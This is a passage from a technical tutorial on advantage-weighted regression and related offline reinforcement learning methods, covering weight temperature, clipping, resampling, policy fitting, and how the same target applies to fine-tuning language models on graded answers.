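exp(1/β) = [km + √(kmν(n − ν))] / [k(ν − k)]

With two passes among eight answers and a target of 4, exp(1/β) is 6.46 and β is 0.54. The target has to be above k, the number of passing answers, because the passing answers all get the same weight, however small β is.

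The best target for the effective fraction depends on how much of the record is good. If one action in ten is worth imitating, the good actions can get at most 40% of the total weight when the effective fraction is one half, whatever function produces the weights. When the effective fraction is 30%, the limit rises to 56%, and the good actions can take all the weight only if the effective fraction is 10% or less. A higher target makes sense when most of the record is decent and the aim is only to favour its better parts.

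*Soft Fitted Q-Iteration without Bellman Completeness* (2025) measured the harm from overly uneven weights, although its weights correct a critic's training for the states that a policy visits and don't depend on advantages. Compared with equal weights, flattened weights raised the return by 4.3 when the median effective fraction was 0.78 and by 6.1 when it was 0.54. The unflattened weights, with a fraction of 0.014, lowered the return by 16.3.

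*Positive-Only Drifting Policy Optimization* (2026) reports problems with both low and high temperatures when training a simulated robot to copy dance movements. At a temperature of 0.02, the effective fraction was 0.11 and training was slow. At 2.0, the weights no longer reflected small differences in reward, and the results were worse than with a mixture of temperatures.

### Clipping and rescaling

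Many implementations cap the weight exp(A/β) at 20, as Peng and colleagues did in 2019. The cap takes effect when A exceeds β log 20, or about 3β. In the running example, the cap changes nothing at β = 2, because a₄'s advantage of 4 is only 2β. At β = 1, it cuts a₄'s weight from 54.6 to 20, but a₄'s share falls only from 0.97 to 0.93.

The table shows the effect for a large record with normally distributed advantages.

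| s/β | Effective fraction, no cap | Examples above the cap | Effective fraction, cap at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | almost none | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.14% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 6.7% | 0.29 |

When s/β is 1, the cap guards against a few outliers. When s/β is 2, the capped examples are 6.7% of the data but hold 37% of the total weight, and they all count equally. The cap then largely determines the result, and training no longer fits the policy to π*.

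Capping also turns the method into a binary filter at very low temperatures. Every action with an advantage clearly above zero gets a weight of 20, and every action with one clearly below zero gets almost none, whereas without the cap the method would single out the best recorded action. A cap also makes baseline errors more harmful. If V is too low by more than 3β plus the size of the worst shortfall in a state, all the actions there reach the cap and training imitates them equally.

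Work from 2026 still uses this kind of cap. In *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy*, Bonetta, Merler and colleagues (2026) clip exponential weights at 20 when training a small policy to imitate a vision-language model's suggestions. They warn that before the learner has seen any success, the critic may be uninformative, in which case the weighting behaves much like plain imitation. *ALOE* (2026) clips the weights for a large robot policy to limit the influence of any single recorded step.

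*Learning to Fold* clips the advantage to between −2 and 2 before taking the exponential, so the largest weight is at most e⁴, or about 55, times the smallest. A limit R on this ratio guarantees an effective fraction of at least 4R/(1+R)², which is 7% here. Capping only the large weights gives no such guarantee, because the small weights can be arbitrarily close to zero.

Tang and colleagues rescale the advantages in every minibatch so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, which avoids tuning β for each task. They use a temperature of 1/3, so the largest weight is about 20 times the smallest. In a minibatch of 256, the effective sample size can't fall below 46. For the running example, the method is equivalent to a β of 7/3, or about 2.33, and gives a₄ a share of 0.74.

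The disadvantage is that two examples set the scale for the whole minibatch. If one advantage is 100 and the rest lie between −1 and 1, the weights of the rest differ by at most 6%. An action's weight also depends on which other examples are in the minibatch. With one temperature for all 12 simulated tasks, Tang and colleagues raised the average success rate of one type of policy from 54.8% to 62.2% and of another from 58.4% to 65.4%. Their method trains only a small network that adjusts the random input to a frozen policy. The gains are for the whole method, so they don't isolate the effect of rescaling.

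Some recent methods combine these precautions or add others. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Generative Trajectory Policies* normalises and clips its weights, and describes training as stable across settings. *OGPO* (2026) keeps the exponential weights but adds a plain imitation loss on successful demonstrations, so a successful demonstration still contributes to training even if the critic gives it a low advantage.

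### Minibatch normalisation and resampling

Dividing by the sum of the weights in a minibatch keeps the training steps at a similar size, but it introduces a bias. The correct divisor is the average weight over the whole record. A minibatch estimates this average from a few examples, including the one being weighted, so an example with a huge weight inflates its own divisor, which reduces its influence.

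With one example per minibatch, every weight becomes 1 and the method is plain imitation. In the running example, minibatches of two give six equally likely pairs of answers. At β = 2, a₄'s share of the weight averages 0.46 over these pairs, instead of the correct 0.80. This average can't exceed 0.5, because half of the pairs don't contain a₄. The bias shrinks as the minibatch grows, but slowly if a few large weights dominate.

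Drawing examples in proportion to their weights and then imitating them equally removes this bias. Cetin, Tirinzoni and colleagues tested the idea in *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They applied it to AWAC (advantage weighted actor critic), a 2020 method that combines exponential weights with a learned critic. Their version, ASAC, stores A/β for every example in a tree so that it can draw examples quickly. It updates a stored value only when that example comes up in training, so some values are out of date, which brings back a small bias.

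The comparison of the two methods used records that mixed data from agents trained for different tasks. The next table adds up scores from four groups of simulated tasks. A score of 100 in a group would match the best recorded runs. All scores come from enlarged networks with either a simple or a more modern design.

| Network and critics | AWAC, minibatch weights | ASAC, resampling |
|---|---|---|
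| Simple, 2 critics | 355.9 | 331.3 |
| Simple, 5 critics | 367.3 | 355.9 |
| Modern, 2 critics | 359.5 | 347.4 |
| Modern, 5 critics | 367.5 | 364.9 |

Resampling did not help in any of these four settings. Cetin and colleagues describe the two methods as on par. They conclude that the variance of the weighted estimate did not limit AWAC and that network size mattered more.

Resampling can still save computation. In *Learning to Fold*, the computer rarely loads or decodes the camera images of low-weight frames, so most of each batch consists of actions worth learning. The folding network also predicts other things, such as the chance of success, and these predictions should reflect all the recorded data. For those predictions, each sampled frame therefore gets a correcting weight inversely proportional to its chance of selection. The developer presents the system as an engineering case study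 with few controlled comparisons, so its contest results don't measure the benefit of resampling.

Grigsby and Qi used a binary filter that in some cases rejected up to 90% of the data, so a batch of 512 might contain only about 50 useful examples. They then kept the filter but sampled the policy's training examples according to their last estimated advantage, giving negative ones almost no chance of being drawn. This helped a lot when good actions were rare. In one dataset, only 100,000 of about 7 million samples came from experts. Another dataset contained only good and expert data.

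| Task | Record | Plain imitation | Filter | Filter and resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | mostly poor | 69 | 502 | 828 |
| Two-legged walking | good and expert | 795 | 834 | 859 |
| Four-legged walking | mostly poor | 99 | 540 | 728 |
| Four-legged walking | good and expert | 689 | 729 | 658 |
| Reaching | mostly poor | 17 | 947 | 961 |
| Reaching | good and expert | 134 | 451 | 137 |

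The results vary considerably between random seeds, especially for reaching with good data. Grigsby and Qi attribute the lower scores on good data to overfitting and instability, and suggest sampling such data more evenly. The contrast with ASAC probably reflects how much of each batch was useless to begin with. Resampling helps find rare good examples but doesn't add any. In the running example at β = 2, a₄ still makes up 80% of the examples the policy trains on, and training still depends heavily on one grade.

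### Exponential weights compared with binary filters

In the most direct early comparison, from 2020, Wang, Novikov and colleagues tested exponential weights, with β = 1 and a cap of 20, against two binary filters. One filter used the average Q of four sampled actions as its baseline, and the other used the highest. Both filters beat exponential weights on five of the six control tasks that the researchers classed as easy. On the hard humanoid-running task, exponential weights scored 586. The average filter, which kept 10–12% of the recorded actions, scored 412, and the maximum filter, which kept 2–5%, scored 226.

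Results were more varied on a second set of tasks, which used more complex bodies and first-person cameras. For a humanoid running down a corridor, exponential weights scored 918, the average filter 484 and the maximum filter 245. For a humanoid crossing gaps, the scores were 546, 149 and 33. But on three of the four tasks with a simulated rodent, at least one filter scored higher than the exponential weights.

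Wang, Novikov and colleagues suggest that an easy task needs only a small amount of good data, so the main danger there is copying poor actions, which exponential weights never fully exclude. A hard task needs more data than a strict filter leaves. They also noticed that the maximum filter accepted more of the recorded actions as the policy improved, even though fewer of those actions should look good compared with a better policy. They take this as a sign that the critic overestimates the value of recorded actions.

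All three versions also used the critic to choose between candidate actions when the policy ran, so the scores don't measure the weight functions alone.

The two studies differ on how much β matters. Wang, Novikov and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 3 on a few tasks and saw little effect. Grigsby and Qi found it decisive when they tested nine exponential variants on three simulated robots. Three variants clipped the advantages, three normalised them, and three used PopArt, which keeps the critic's outputs on a standard scale. PopArt with β = 0.1 had the best score of the nine on one robot (4,509) and the worst on another (26, compared with 3,622 for the best variant). Grigsby and Qi concluded that no setting was a safe default, and used a binary filter in the rest of their experiments.

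Grigsby and Qi's nine-variant test shows that exponential weights are hard to tune, but it doesn't show that a binary filter scores higher, because it didn't include one. The three variants with clipped advantages were among the best five on all three robots, while normalised advantages did much worse on two of them. They use "noise" to mean poor actions in the data, so their experiments don't show how errors in the scores affect either function. They also tried a filter that accepted an action only if a statistical test favoured it over the policy's own actions, but its final performance only matched the simpler filter's.

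A compromise is to keep samples with negative advantages but give them less weight. *LAPO* (2022), an offline method that was sensitive to the temperature, gives samples with positive advantages a weight of 0.9 and those with negative advantages 0.1. The normalised score, averaged over 12 tasks, was 64 with equal weights, 86 with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, 91 with 0.9 and 0.1, and 85 with 0.99 and 0.01. Unequal weights clearly help, but with three seeds per task, the differences between the three unequal settings are small compared with the uncertainty.

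In theory, exponential weights stay closer to the recorded behaviour than a filter with the same effective sample size does. The next table compares exponential weights with keeping the top fraction, assuming that advantages are accurate and normally distributed with standard deviation s in every state.

| Effective fraction | Average advantage, exponential | Average advantage, top fraction | Divergence from μ, exponential | Divergence from μ, top fraction |
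|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.83s | 0.80s | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| 0.37 | 1.00s | 1.02s | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 1.52s | 1.76s | 1.15 | 2.30 |

At the same effective sample size, a strict filter gets a higher average advantage than exponential weights, but its policy moves twice as far from μ in KL divergence. Exponential weights are better if the priority is to stay close to the recorded behaviour. Staying close matters most in long tasks, where a changed policy can reach unfamiliar states. For single graded answers, a filter is a more reasonable choice if its cut-off is well placed.

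### What to log during training

The effective sample size is the first number to log, both for the whole record and for each minibatch. If it is close to the number of examples, the weights are nearly equal, either because β is too high or because the advantages are too small. Advantages that are too small mean that the critic is uninformative or V has memorised the returns. If the effective sample size is close to 1, β is too low or there is an outlier. A sudden fall during training usually means that the scale of the critic's output has changed. Grigsby and Qi found that the distribution of advantages settled after the first few thousand training steps, so it makes sense to choose β after that point. Even when the effective sample size shows that the weights are not too concentrated, the largest weights may still be on the wrong actions.

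The share of weights that are clipped shows whether the cap limits only a few extreme weights or sets many of them. It also helps to log the clipped examples' share of the total weight, which can be much larger than their share of the data. If most clipped examples come from a few prompts or states, the baseline for those prompts or states is probably too low.

The third check is to compare the weighted policy with plain imitation, to see whether the weights affect the policy at all. This requires training a second policy on the same record with equal weights, as an estimate of μ. The formula for π* gives the expected gap. The advantages of a₄ and a₁ differ by 7, so at β = 2 the weighted policy should raise the log-probability of a₄ relative to a₁ by 7/2 = 3.5 more than the equally weighted policy does. If the measured difference is 0.3, the weights have had little effect, even if they look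 sharp. When states don't repeat, one can plot the difference between the two policies' log-probabilities against the advantage for held-out examples. The slope should be roughly 1/β where the weights are below the cap, and a slope near zero means that the weighted policy has learned little more than plain imitation.

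## Fitting the policy to the weighted data

Even if every weight is correct, the fitted policy can perform much worse than π*. The network may be able to represent only simple distributions, or it may be flexible enough to memorise the recorded data.

### Averaging over good actions

Robot actions are usually continuous quantities, such as positions or torques. A common policy for them is a normal distribution whose centre comes from the network. In a single state, maximising Σ w · log π(a|s) for a normal distribution with centre m and standard deviation σ means minimising

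Σ w · [(a − m)²/(2σ²) + log σ]

The best m is the weighted mean of the recorded actions, and the best σ² is their weighted variance.

Suppose a robot can grip a collar at either end, at position −1 or +1, and misses if it is more than 0.2 away from both. The recorded grips are split equally between these two positions, and all of them succeeded. Their weights are equal, so the fitted Gaussian has centre 0 and σ = 1. A robot that executes the centre of this distribution always misses, and one that samples from it succeeds about 19% of the time.

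No choice of β helps here, because both advantages are zero. A low β can help if one grip is better. If the left grip works only 70% of the time, the advantages are −0.15 and +0.15. At β = 0.3, the right grip has 73% of the weight and the centre is at 0.46, which is still a miss. The centre comes within 0.2 of the right grip only when that grip has at least 90% of the weight, which requires β to be 0.136 or less.

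The averaging comes from the order of the two policies in KL(π*‖π). This divergence is large if π gives little probability to an action that π* favours, so a policy with one peak has to spread over both grips. KL(π‖π*) instead penalises probability in the gap between them, so the policy would concentrate on one grip. Another solution is to divide the positions into bins and give each bin its own probability, as a language model does for tokens.

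Cetin and colleagues found this kind of mismatch on a simulated running task. They estimated π* with a flexible density model and compared it with the best-fitting normal distribution. When the record included data from other tasks, the centre of the normal distribution was far from the target. Yet performance collapsed when they used more flexible policies or reversed the divergence, so they concluded that the normal distribution has a useful regularising effect. One possible reason is that a more flexible policy also reproduces errors in the estimated advantages.

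### The pull of distant actions

With a fixed σ, the weighted fit is weighted least squares. Each recorded action a pulls the centre m towards it in proportion to its weight times its distance from the centre, w · |a − m|, so a poor action with a small weight can still move the centre a lot if it is far from it.

Hu (2025), in *CAWR*, derives a bound on this effect. The name stands for corruption-averse advantage-weighted regression, where "corruption" means poor actions in the data rather than wrong scores. Let ε be the fraction of recorded actions in a state that are poor, m⁺ the centre fitted to the good actions alone, and m* the centre fitted to all of them. Then

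|m* − m⁺| ≤ ε · E_poor[w · |a − m⁺|] / E[w]

The numerator averages over the poor actions and the denominator over all actions. For one-dimensional actions, equality holds if all the poor actions lie on the same side of m⁺.

Suppose 30% of the actions are poor and their advantages are 1 lower than those of the good actions. At β = 0.5, the poor actions have only 5.5% of the total weight. They shift the centre by 0.055 if they are one unit away from the good actions, but by 0.27 if they are five units away. Halving β reduces the larger shift to 0.04, but it also reduces the effective sample size if the good actions differ in advantage among themselves.

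Hu replaces the squared error with losses that limit the pull of distant actions. The table shows the pull of equally weighted actions at several distances d. The Huber loss is quadratic up to a chosen distance, here 1, and linear beyond it. Hu's "Flat" loss adds a constant inside a logarithm, as in −log(exp(−d²) + 0.1), so the pull approaches zero as d grows.

| Loss | d = 0.5 | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 5 |
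|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Absolute error | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Huber | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Flat | 0.89 | 1.57 | 0.62 | 0.00 |

Minimising absolute error moves the centre to the weighted median. In the example with 30% poor actions, the median stays among the good actions however far away the poor ones are. In the collar example, the median moves to the better grip once that grip has more than half the weight. If the weights are equal, every point between the two grips fits equally well, so the robot may still miss.

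The Flat loss can have several minima, so the result depends on where training starts. Hu starts with settings that keep all the actions in the region where the loss is convex, then gradually narrows that region. The bound assumes a convex loss, so it doesn't cover the narrowed version.

Hu first compared the losses on a dataset from a partly trained hopping robot, using a fixed critic. Squared error and Huber both scored 59.1, absolute error 61.3 and Flat 76.2. A fourth loss, Skew, whose pull fades more slowly than Flat's, scored 70.8. Standard deviations were 6 to 12 points, so only the larger gains are noteworthy.

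The full method uses absolute error and resamples the data to favour high advantages. Most of its gain came from resampling. On a running task with a mixture of medium and expert data, squared error scored 62.6 and absolute error 59.1. Resampling raised these scores to 92.6 and 93.3. The loss still contains the exponential weight, so an action's advantage counts twice, which sharpens the weights much as a lower β would. Hu's squared-error baseline is a reproduction of IQL, and Kostrikov and colleagues reported 86.7 for IQL on the same dataset, which makes the gain less impressive. All of Hu's scores are the best reached up to that point in training, and finding the best policy requires running it.

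### Networks that can fit every example

Kozakowski and colleagues showed that AWR can turn into plain imitation when each state has one recorded action. In *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) analyse a broader version of the problem for networks large enough to fit every example. They call an objective *action-stable* in a state if the same prediction is optimal whichever action was recorded there.

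Suppose someone flips a coin in each state to choose between two actions and records the choices, and a second record contains the opposite action every time. The best policy is the same for both records. A network that predicts rewards can fit both with the same correct predictions, so its objective is action-stable. A policy that gives high probability to the recorded actions has to reverse its choice in every state when the second record replaces the first.

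The proofs cover objectives that multiply π(a|s) by a number, whereas AWR multiplies log π(a|s) by a weight. The same reasoning applies to AWR because its weights are always positive. In a state with one recorded action, the best-fitting policy always chooses that action, so if the other action had been recorded instead, the policy would always choose that one.

A binary filter can avoid this if only one action in a state has a positive advantage. The filter then drops every example of the other actions, so a policy that always takes the good action is optimal for either record. But this requires a baseline that separates the best action from the rest, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues point out that finding one is generally as hard as learning Q.

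They also prove a lower bound on the reward lost in the recorded states when there are two actions. If the behaviour policy takes each action with probability at least τ and the objective is unstable everywhere, the expected loss is at least τ times the average difference in value between the actions. For example, suppose a collar grip always earns 0.8, a hem grip always earns 0.3, and 60% of the recorded grips are collar grips. Then τ is 0.4 and the difference in value is 0.5, so the bound is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. A network that memorises the record loses exactly this much, because it earns 0.6 on average and the best policy earns 0.8.

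The bound doesn't cover new states, where a network might generalise well despite memorising the training data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that a nearest-neighbour policy can fail on new states even with unlimited data, but they only conjecture the same for neural networks. In one experiment, they trained a network 20 times on the same 100 states, drawing new actions each time. The policies differed greatly between runs when trained directly, but hardly at all when the researchers first fitted the rewards and then chose the action with the highest predicted reward.

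Another experiment turned an image-labelling dataset into a choice between ten labels. Rewards of 1.1 for a correct label and 0.1 for a wrong one gave much worse policies than rewards of 0.9 and −0.1, although the difference between the two rewards was the same. The negative reward made the objective action-stable. Subtracting a baseline can't do the same for AWR, because the exponential turns negative advantages into small positive weights.

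In practice, training usually stops before the network fits every example perfectly. Each weight multiplies its example's gradient, so the network tends to learn heavily weighted examples sooner, and the weights can still affect the result when training stops. Lower training loss is therefore a poor reason to keep training.

### Following the critic's gradient

Instead of weighting recorded actions, a policy can move its own action in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. The method known as DDPG+BC maximises the average of

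Q(s, m(s)) + α · log π(a|s)

where m(s) is the policy's central action. The first term follows the critic's gradient, and the second is plain imitation of the recorded action. A larger α keeps the policy closer to the record.

Seohong Park and colleagues compared this method with AWR in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*. They also tested a method that samples several actions from an imitation policy and takes the one the critic rates highest. They trained the critics independently of the policy, so all three methods could use the same critic. They used two critics in each of eight environments, giving 16 settings. Within each setting, they separately varied the amount of data for the critic and for the policy, and tuned each method for every combination. The study has 15,488 runs, with eight random seeds per combination.

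The gradient method matched or beat AWR in 15 of the 16 settings, counting scores within 5% of the best as ties. The next table shows some of the results.

| Task and critic | AWR | Gradient with imitation | Best of several samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory walking data, IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Exploratory running data, IQL | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| Exploratory running data, SARSA | 78 | 131 | 89 |
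| Maze with varying goals, IQL | 51 | 58 | 58 |
| Maze with varying goals, contrastive critic | 37 | 58 | 51 |
| Kitchen tasks, IQL | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Hopping, IQL | 53 | 52 | 43 |
| Manipulation from images, IQL | 23 | 20 | 14 |

The largest gaps were on walking and running data from agents that explored without trying to solve the task. In the 12 settings that used other data, the gradient method led by more than 8 points only once. Park and colleagues still advise always using it instead of weighted imitation, which is a strong conclusion given these mostly modest differences. Their comparison also covers only continuous actions. With discrete actions, the gradient method needs modification, and a system can use Q to choose an action directly.

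### Why the gradient can do better, and when it fails

AWR's central action is a weighted average of recorded actions, so it stays within their range. Suppose the recorded actions in a state are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and each action's advantage equals its position, so the best action is +1. AWR's central action is then coth(1/β) − β, and the effective fraction of the recorded data is β · tanh(1/β).

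| β | Centre | Effective fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

AWR can get close to the best action only by ignoring most of the data. The gradient method can move the centre to +1, or beyond it, without discarding examples. In the exploratory walking task, Park and colleagues found that AWR's actions stayed near the middle of the range, while the gradient method's actions spread much further out. On a maze dataset with only 100,000 steps, AWR overfitted severely at β = 1/3.

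In the maze, extra data for the critic did little to improve AWR's score. At every temperature tested, the score depended mainly on the amount of data for fitting the policy. With α = 1, the gradient method benefited from more data of either kind.

However, the gradient method needs the critic's slope to be correct at the policy's own action, which may not be in the record. Suppose a state has two recorded actions, 0.4 and 0.6, with the same true value, but the critic mistakenly rates the second 0.1 higher, giving an apparent slope of 0.5. At β = 0.2, AWR moves the centre only from 0.50 to 0.52, and no temperature can move it past 0.6. If the slope stays the same outside this range, the gradient method moves the centre to 0.5 + 0.5σ²/α. When σ²/α = 1, the centre moves to 1.0, far outside the range of recorded actions.

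Dense data around the policy's actions makes such errors less likely, because the critic has to fit many nearby values. Cetin and colleagues sampled 50 actions from a trained policy and executed the one with the highest Q. For IQL, this raised the average score from 65.2 to 77.2 in mazes but lowered it from 88.1 to 72.3 on walking and running tasks. They attribute the difference to the maze data's better coverage of the actions that the policy samples.

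Their experiments also contradict the advice to always avoid weighting. They tested TD3+BC, which follows the critic's gradient with an imitation penalty, and the weighted method AWAC, which updates its critic the same way. The table shows total scores for large networks, using each method's better result with or without the 50-action sampling.

| Data | IQL | AWAC | TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six mazes | 463 | 425 | 338 |
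| Nine standard locomotion datasets | 811 | 813 | 815 |
| Six locomotion datasets, 90% random runs | 501 | 366 | 327 |

TD3+BC matches the weighted methods on the standard locomotion data but does considerably worse in the mazes. Unlike Park and colleagues' critics, its critic trains alongside the policy and uses the policy's actions in its targets, so if the policy chooses an action that the critic overrates, the error can spread to earlier states. The gradient method is better when the critic trains separately and the data covers many actions around the policy's own. If the recorded actions are sparse, weighting is safer because it limits how far errors in the critic can move the policy.

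### Unfamiliar states and data from other tasks

A good fit to the recorded data doesn't guarantee good actions in the states the new policy reaches. Park and colleagues trained IQL policies on fixed data for six tasks, then let them collect new experience and continue training. They measured how far the policies' actions were from an expert's. In many tasks, the new experience reduced this error in the states the policies visited when they ran, but left it flat on the original data and on held-out data of the same kind. The error in the visited states was also the best predictor of performance.

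Park and colleagues therefore recommend collecting data from a wide range of states, even if the recorded actions are worse. In a maze and a hand-manipulation task, adding noise to an expert's actions generally improved the policies later trained on the data. They also suggest adjusting each action when the policy runs, by taking a small step along the critic's gradient. This improved performance on many tasks without further training, but it again depends on the critic's slope.

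Adding data can lower performance even when its rewards are correct for the task. Cetin and colleagues added records from agents trained for different tasks, after relabelling the rewards for the task of interest. Performance fell by an average of 26.5% for IQL, 28.65% for AWAC and 18.26% for TD3+BC. For example, AWAC could teach a simulated humanoid to stand from any one of three datasets, recorded from agents learning to stand, walk and run, but it failed almost completely on the three combined.

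Larger networks mostly fixed this. Cetin and colleagues enlarged the policy network from two layers of 256 units to five layers of 1,024 and added one layer to the critic. The next table shows total scores across four simulated bodies. A total of 400 would match the best recorded runs.

| Method | One task's data, small network | Mixed data, small network | Mixed data, large network |
|---|---|---|---|
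| IQL | 360 | 285 | 373 |
| AWAC | 356 | 276 | 356 |
| TD3+BC | 327 | 276 | 370 |

A network that has to cover walking, running and standing may not have enough capacity to fit the relevant states well. This is consistent with AWR trading off accuracy between states, but the improvement for TD3+BC shows that the capacity problem isn't specific to weighting.

The large networks here evidently kept the benefit of the weights. This is consistent with the finding that very large networks can make weights irrelevant, because that finding applies to networks that fit every recorded action. The network should therefore be large enough to distinguish the tasks, with checks on held-out data that the policy still favours high-advantage actions.

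### Diffusion and flow policies

Many recent robot policies generate actions with a diffusion or flow model, which starts from random noise and turns it into an action over several steps. Such a model can represent several separate good actions. To train a flow model, one takes a recorded action a, random noise z and a random time t between 0 and 1, and mixes them into x = (1 − t)z + t·a. A network v then learns to predict the direction from the noise to the action:

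minimise the average of w · ‖v(x,t,s) − (a − z)‖²

The loss is still a squared error, but it no longer makes the policy average the collar's two grips. At first, v points somewhere between the grips. Once x has moved towards one grip, most of the recorded actions that could have produced that x are on the same side, so v points there. An exact fit generates each grip in proportion to its total weight.

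The weighted loss thus also works for flow models, with no need to calculate log π(a|s). Flow policies can still memorise a small dataset, and a few large weights can still dominate their training. Following a critic's gradient also takes more compute, because the gradient has to pass through every generation step.

*OGPO* uses weighted flow training for π0 and π0.5, two vision-language-action models. These models take camera images and written instructions and produce robot actions. OGPO divides each recorded run into stages wherever the gripper opens or closes, and assigns a reward for completing each stage. For failed runs, a separate vision-language model judges which stages succeeded. OGPO then estimates advantages from several steps of rewards plus a learned value. It clips the normalised advantages at 3 and uses β = 1, so the largest weight is about 20.

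On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, a π0.5 model trained on a few demonstrations succeeded 77.1% of the time. OGPO raised this to 97.1%, compared with 96.85% for a model trained to imitate the full demonstration set and 98.0% for PPO, which collected new experience in the simulator. The gain was largest on long tasks, where the success rate rose from 43.9% to 93.2%. On MetaWorld, another benchmark, OGPO raised the success rate of π0 from 50.8% to 81.0%, while PPO reached 85.8%.

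These gains come from weighting together with additional training, new reward labels and data from failed runs, so a comparison with the same number of training steps is more informative. After 3,000 steps, π0 with OGPO succeeded on 93.6% of one LIBERO group and 92.3% of another, while plain imitation reached 80.0% and 81.2%.

The added imitation loss on successful demonstrations seems essential. On the second of these groups, success was 92.3% when imitation made up 40% of the total loss, 82.8% when it made up 70%, and 79.6% when it made up 10%, which was no better than plain imitation. All the experiments were in simulation, and none compared weighting with the gradient method or with other ways of using the same advantages.

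### Conditioning on the advantage

A policy can also take the advantage as an input. During training, each recorded action comes with a label such as "good" or "poor", and the policy learns to imitate every action given its label. When the robot runs, the policy always receives the label "good".

Bayes' rule gives the exact policy that this produces:

π(a|s, good) = μ(a|s) · P(good|s,a) / P(good|s)

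If "good" means that the advantage exceeds a fixed cut-off, P(good|s,a) is 1 for actions above the cut-off and 0 for the rest, so the result is the same as with a binary filter. In practice, though, the network also trains on the poor actions, which can teach it about images, movements and instructions without making those actions more likely under the "good" label.

*π∗0.6* (2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, introduces RECAP, a training method that uses a two-valued label of this kind. The method combines demonstrations, the robot's own experience and human corrections, and a separate value model supplies the advantages. With RECAP, a large robot model can keep its ordinary imitation loss, including for the part that produces tokens one at a time.

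An earlier method, CFGRL, keeps the cut-off at zero and strengthens the label's effect when the policy runs. It compares the policy's predictions with and without the label and exaggerates the difference. With a guidance strength of g, the resulting policy is proportional to

μ(a|s) · P(good|s,a)^g

This has the same form as exponential weighting, with log P(good|s,a) in place of the advantage and β = 1/g. If one action has a 90% chance of being labelled good and another has a 60% chance, the label multiplies the odds of choosing the first over the second by 1.5 at g = 1 and by 7.6 at g = 5. Physical Intelligence warns that strong guidance can push actions to the extremes of their range and make a robot move aggressively, so the company adjusts the cut-off instead.

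Later work differs mainly in how it produces and uses the label. *ALIGN* (2026) trains a model to predict the category directly instead of estimating a continuous advantage and applying a cut-off. *D&A* (2026) applies conditioning to π0.5 and calculates the advantage as the observed return minus the average value over the whole dataset. This ranks all recorded actions on one scale, but the result can reflect the situation more than the action. If the overall average is 0.2, a hem grip with a return of 0.3 on a flat shirt gets an advantage of 0.1, while the best possible grip on a tangled shirt, with a return of 0.1, gets −0.1. When all the actions in a state tend to get the same label, training does little to link the label to the action.

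Policies may ignore the advantage for other reasons too. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) reports that conditioned policies often fail to produce actions with the requested advantage and can revert to plain imitation. Even a policy that follows the request only aims for that level of advantage, so it doesn't necessarily choose the best action. The paper's method samples additional actions from an imitation policy, estimates their advantages and adds them to the training data. Each state then has several actions with different advantages, so the policy can learn how the advantage input should affect its action. The method outperformed earlier offline algorithms across 26 long tasks with sparse rewards. The critic must score actions that aren't in the original dataset, but most of them are close to the data because they come from an imitation policy.

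## Training language models on graded answers

A language model's answer to a prompt is a single graded step, so s is the prompt, a is the whole answer and r is its grade. Training usually starts from a *reference policy*, π_ref, often the model after ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The usual aim is to raise the expected grade while paying a penalty for moving away from that starting point:

maximise E_π[r(s,a)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

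This is the problem behind AWR's weights, with π_ref in place of the behaviour policy μ, and the solution has the same form:

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp(r(s,a)/β) / Z(s)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(s,a) − V*(s) = β · log [π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)], with V*(s) = β log Z(s)

The difference between an answer's grade and V* therefore determines how much training should raise or lower the answer's probability. In the running example, a₁, a₂, a₃ and a₄ have grades of 3, 5, 6 and 10. If π_ref produces each a quarter of the time and β = 2, V* is 7.67. Training should multiply the probability of a₄ by exp((10 − 7.67)/2), or 3.2, and that of a₁ by 0.10.

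### Different losses for one target

Weighted fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and squared-error methods all aim at a policy of this form. Writing h(a) for log[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)], their losses are

```
weighted fine-tuning   minimise  −exp((r − V)/β) · log π(a|s)
DPO                    minimise  log(1 + exp(−β(h(a) − h(b)))),  a preferred to b
squared error          minimise  ½ (r − V − β h(a))²
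```

Weighted fine-tuning is AWR in which each action is a whole answer. The squared-error loss fits the rearranged formula directly, so it is zero for every answer when π = π* and V = V*.

DPO applies the formula to two answers, a and b, and subtracts one result from the other. V* cancels, which leaves r_a − r_b = β(h(a) − h(b)) at the optimum. DPO puts this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula for the probability that a is preferred to b, and maximises the probability of the recorded preferences. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* points out that several pairwise methods differ only in the function they apply to β(h(a) − h(b)). IPO, for example, uses the square of its distance from 1.

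Weighted fine-tuning reweights μ, the distribution that generated the recorded answers, so its target is proportional to μ · exp(r/β). This target equals π* only if π_ref generated the answers. Suppose two answers have equal grades and π_ref produces them equally often, but the recorded answers are split 90/10 between them. Weighted fine-tuning keeps the 90/10 split, while an exact squared-error fit keeps the even split of π_ref.

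The better choice depends on the record. If a stronger model wrote the answers, staying close to π_ref can be a handicap. With grades between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, π* can raise an answer's probability by a factor of at most e¹⁰, about 22,000. A method of proof that appears in one in a billion of π_ref's answers would appear in at most about 0.002% of π*'s. Weighted fine-tuning has no such limit, because it imitates the proofs in the record however unlikely they are under π_ref.

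### What happens to a bad answer

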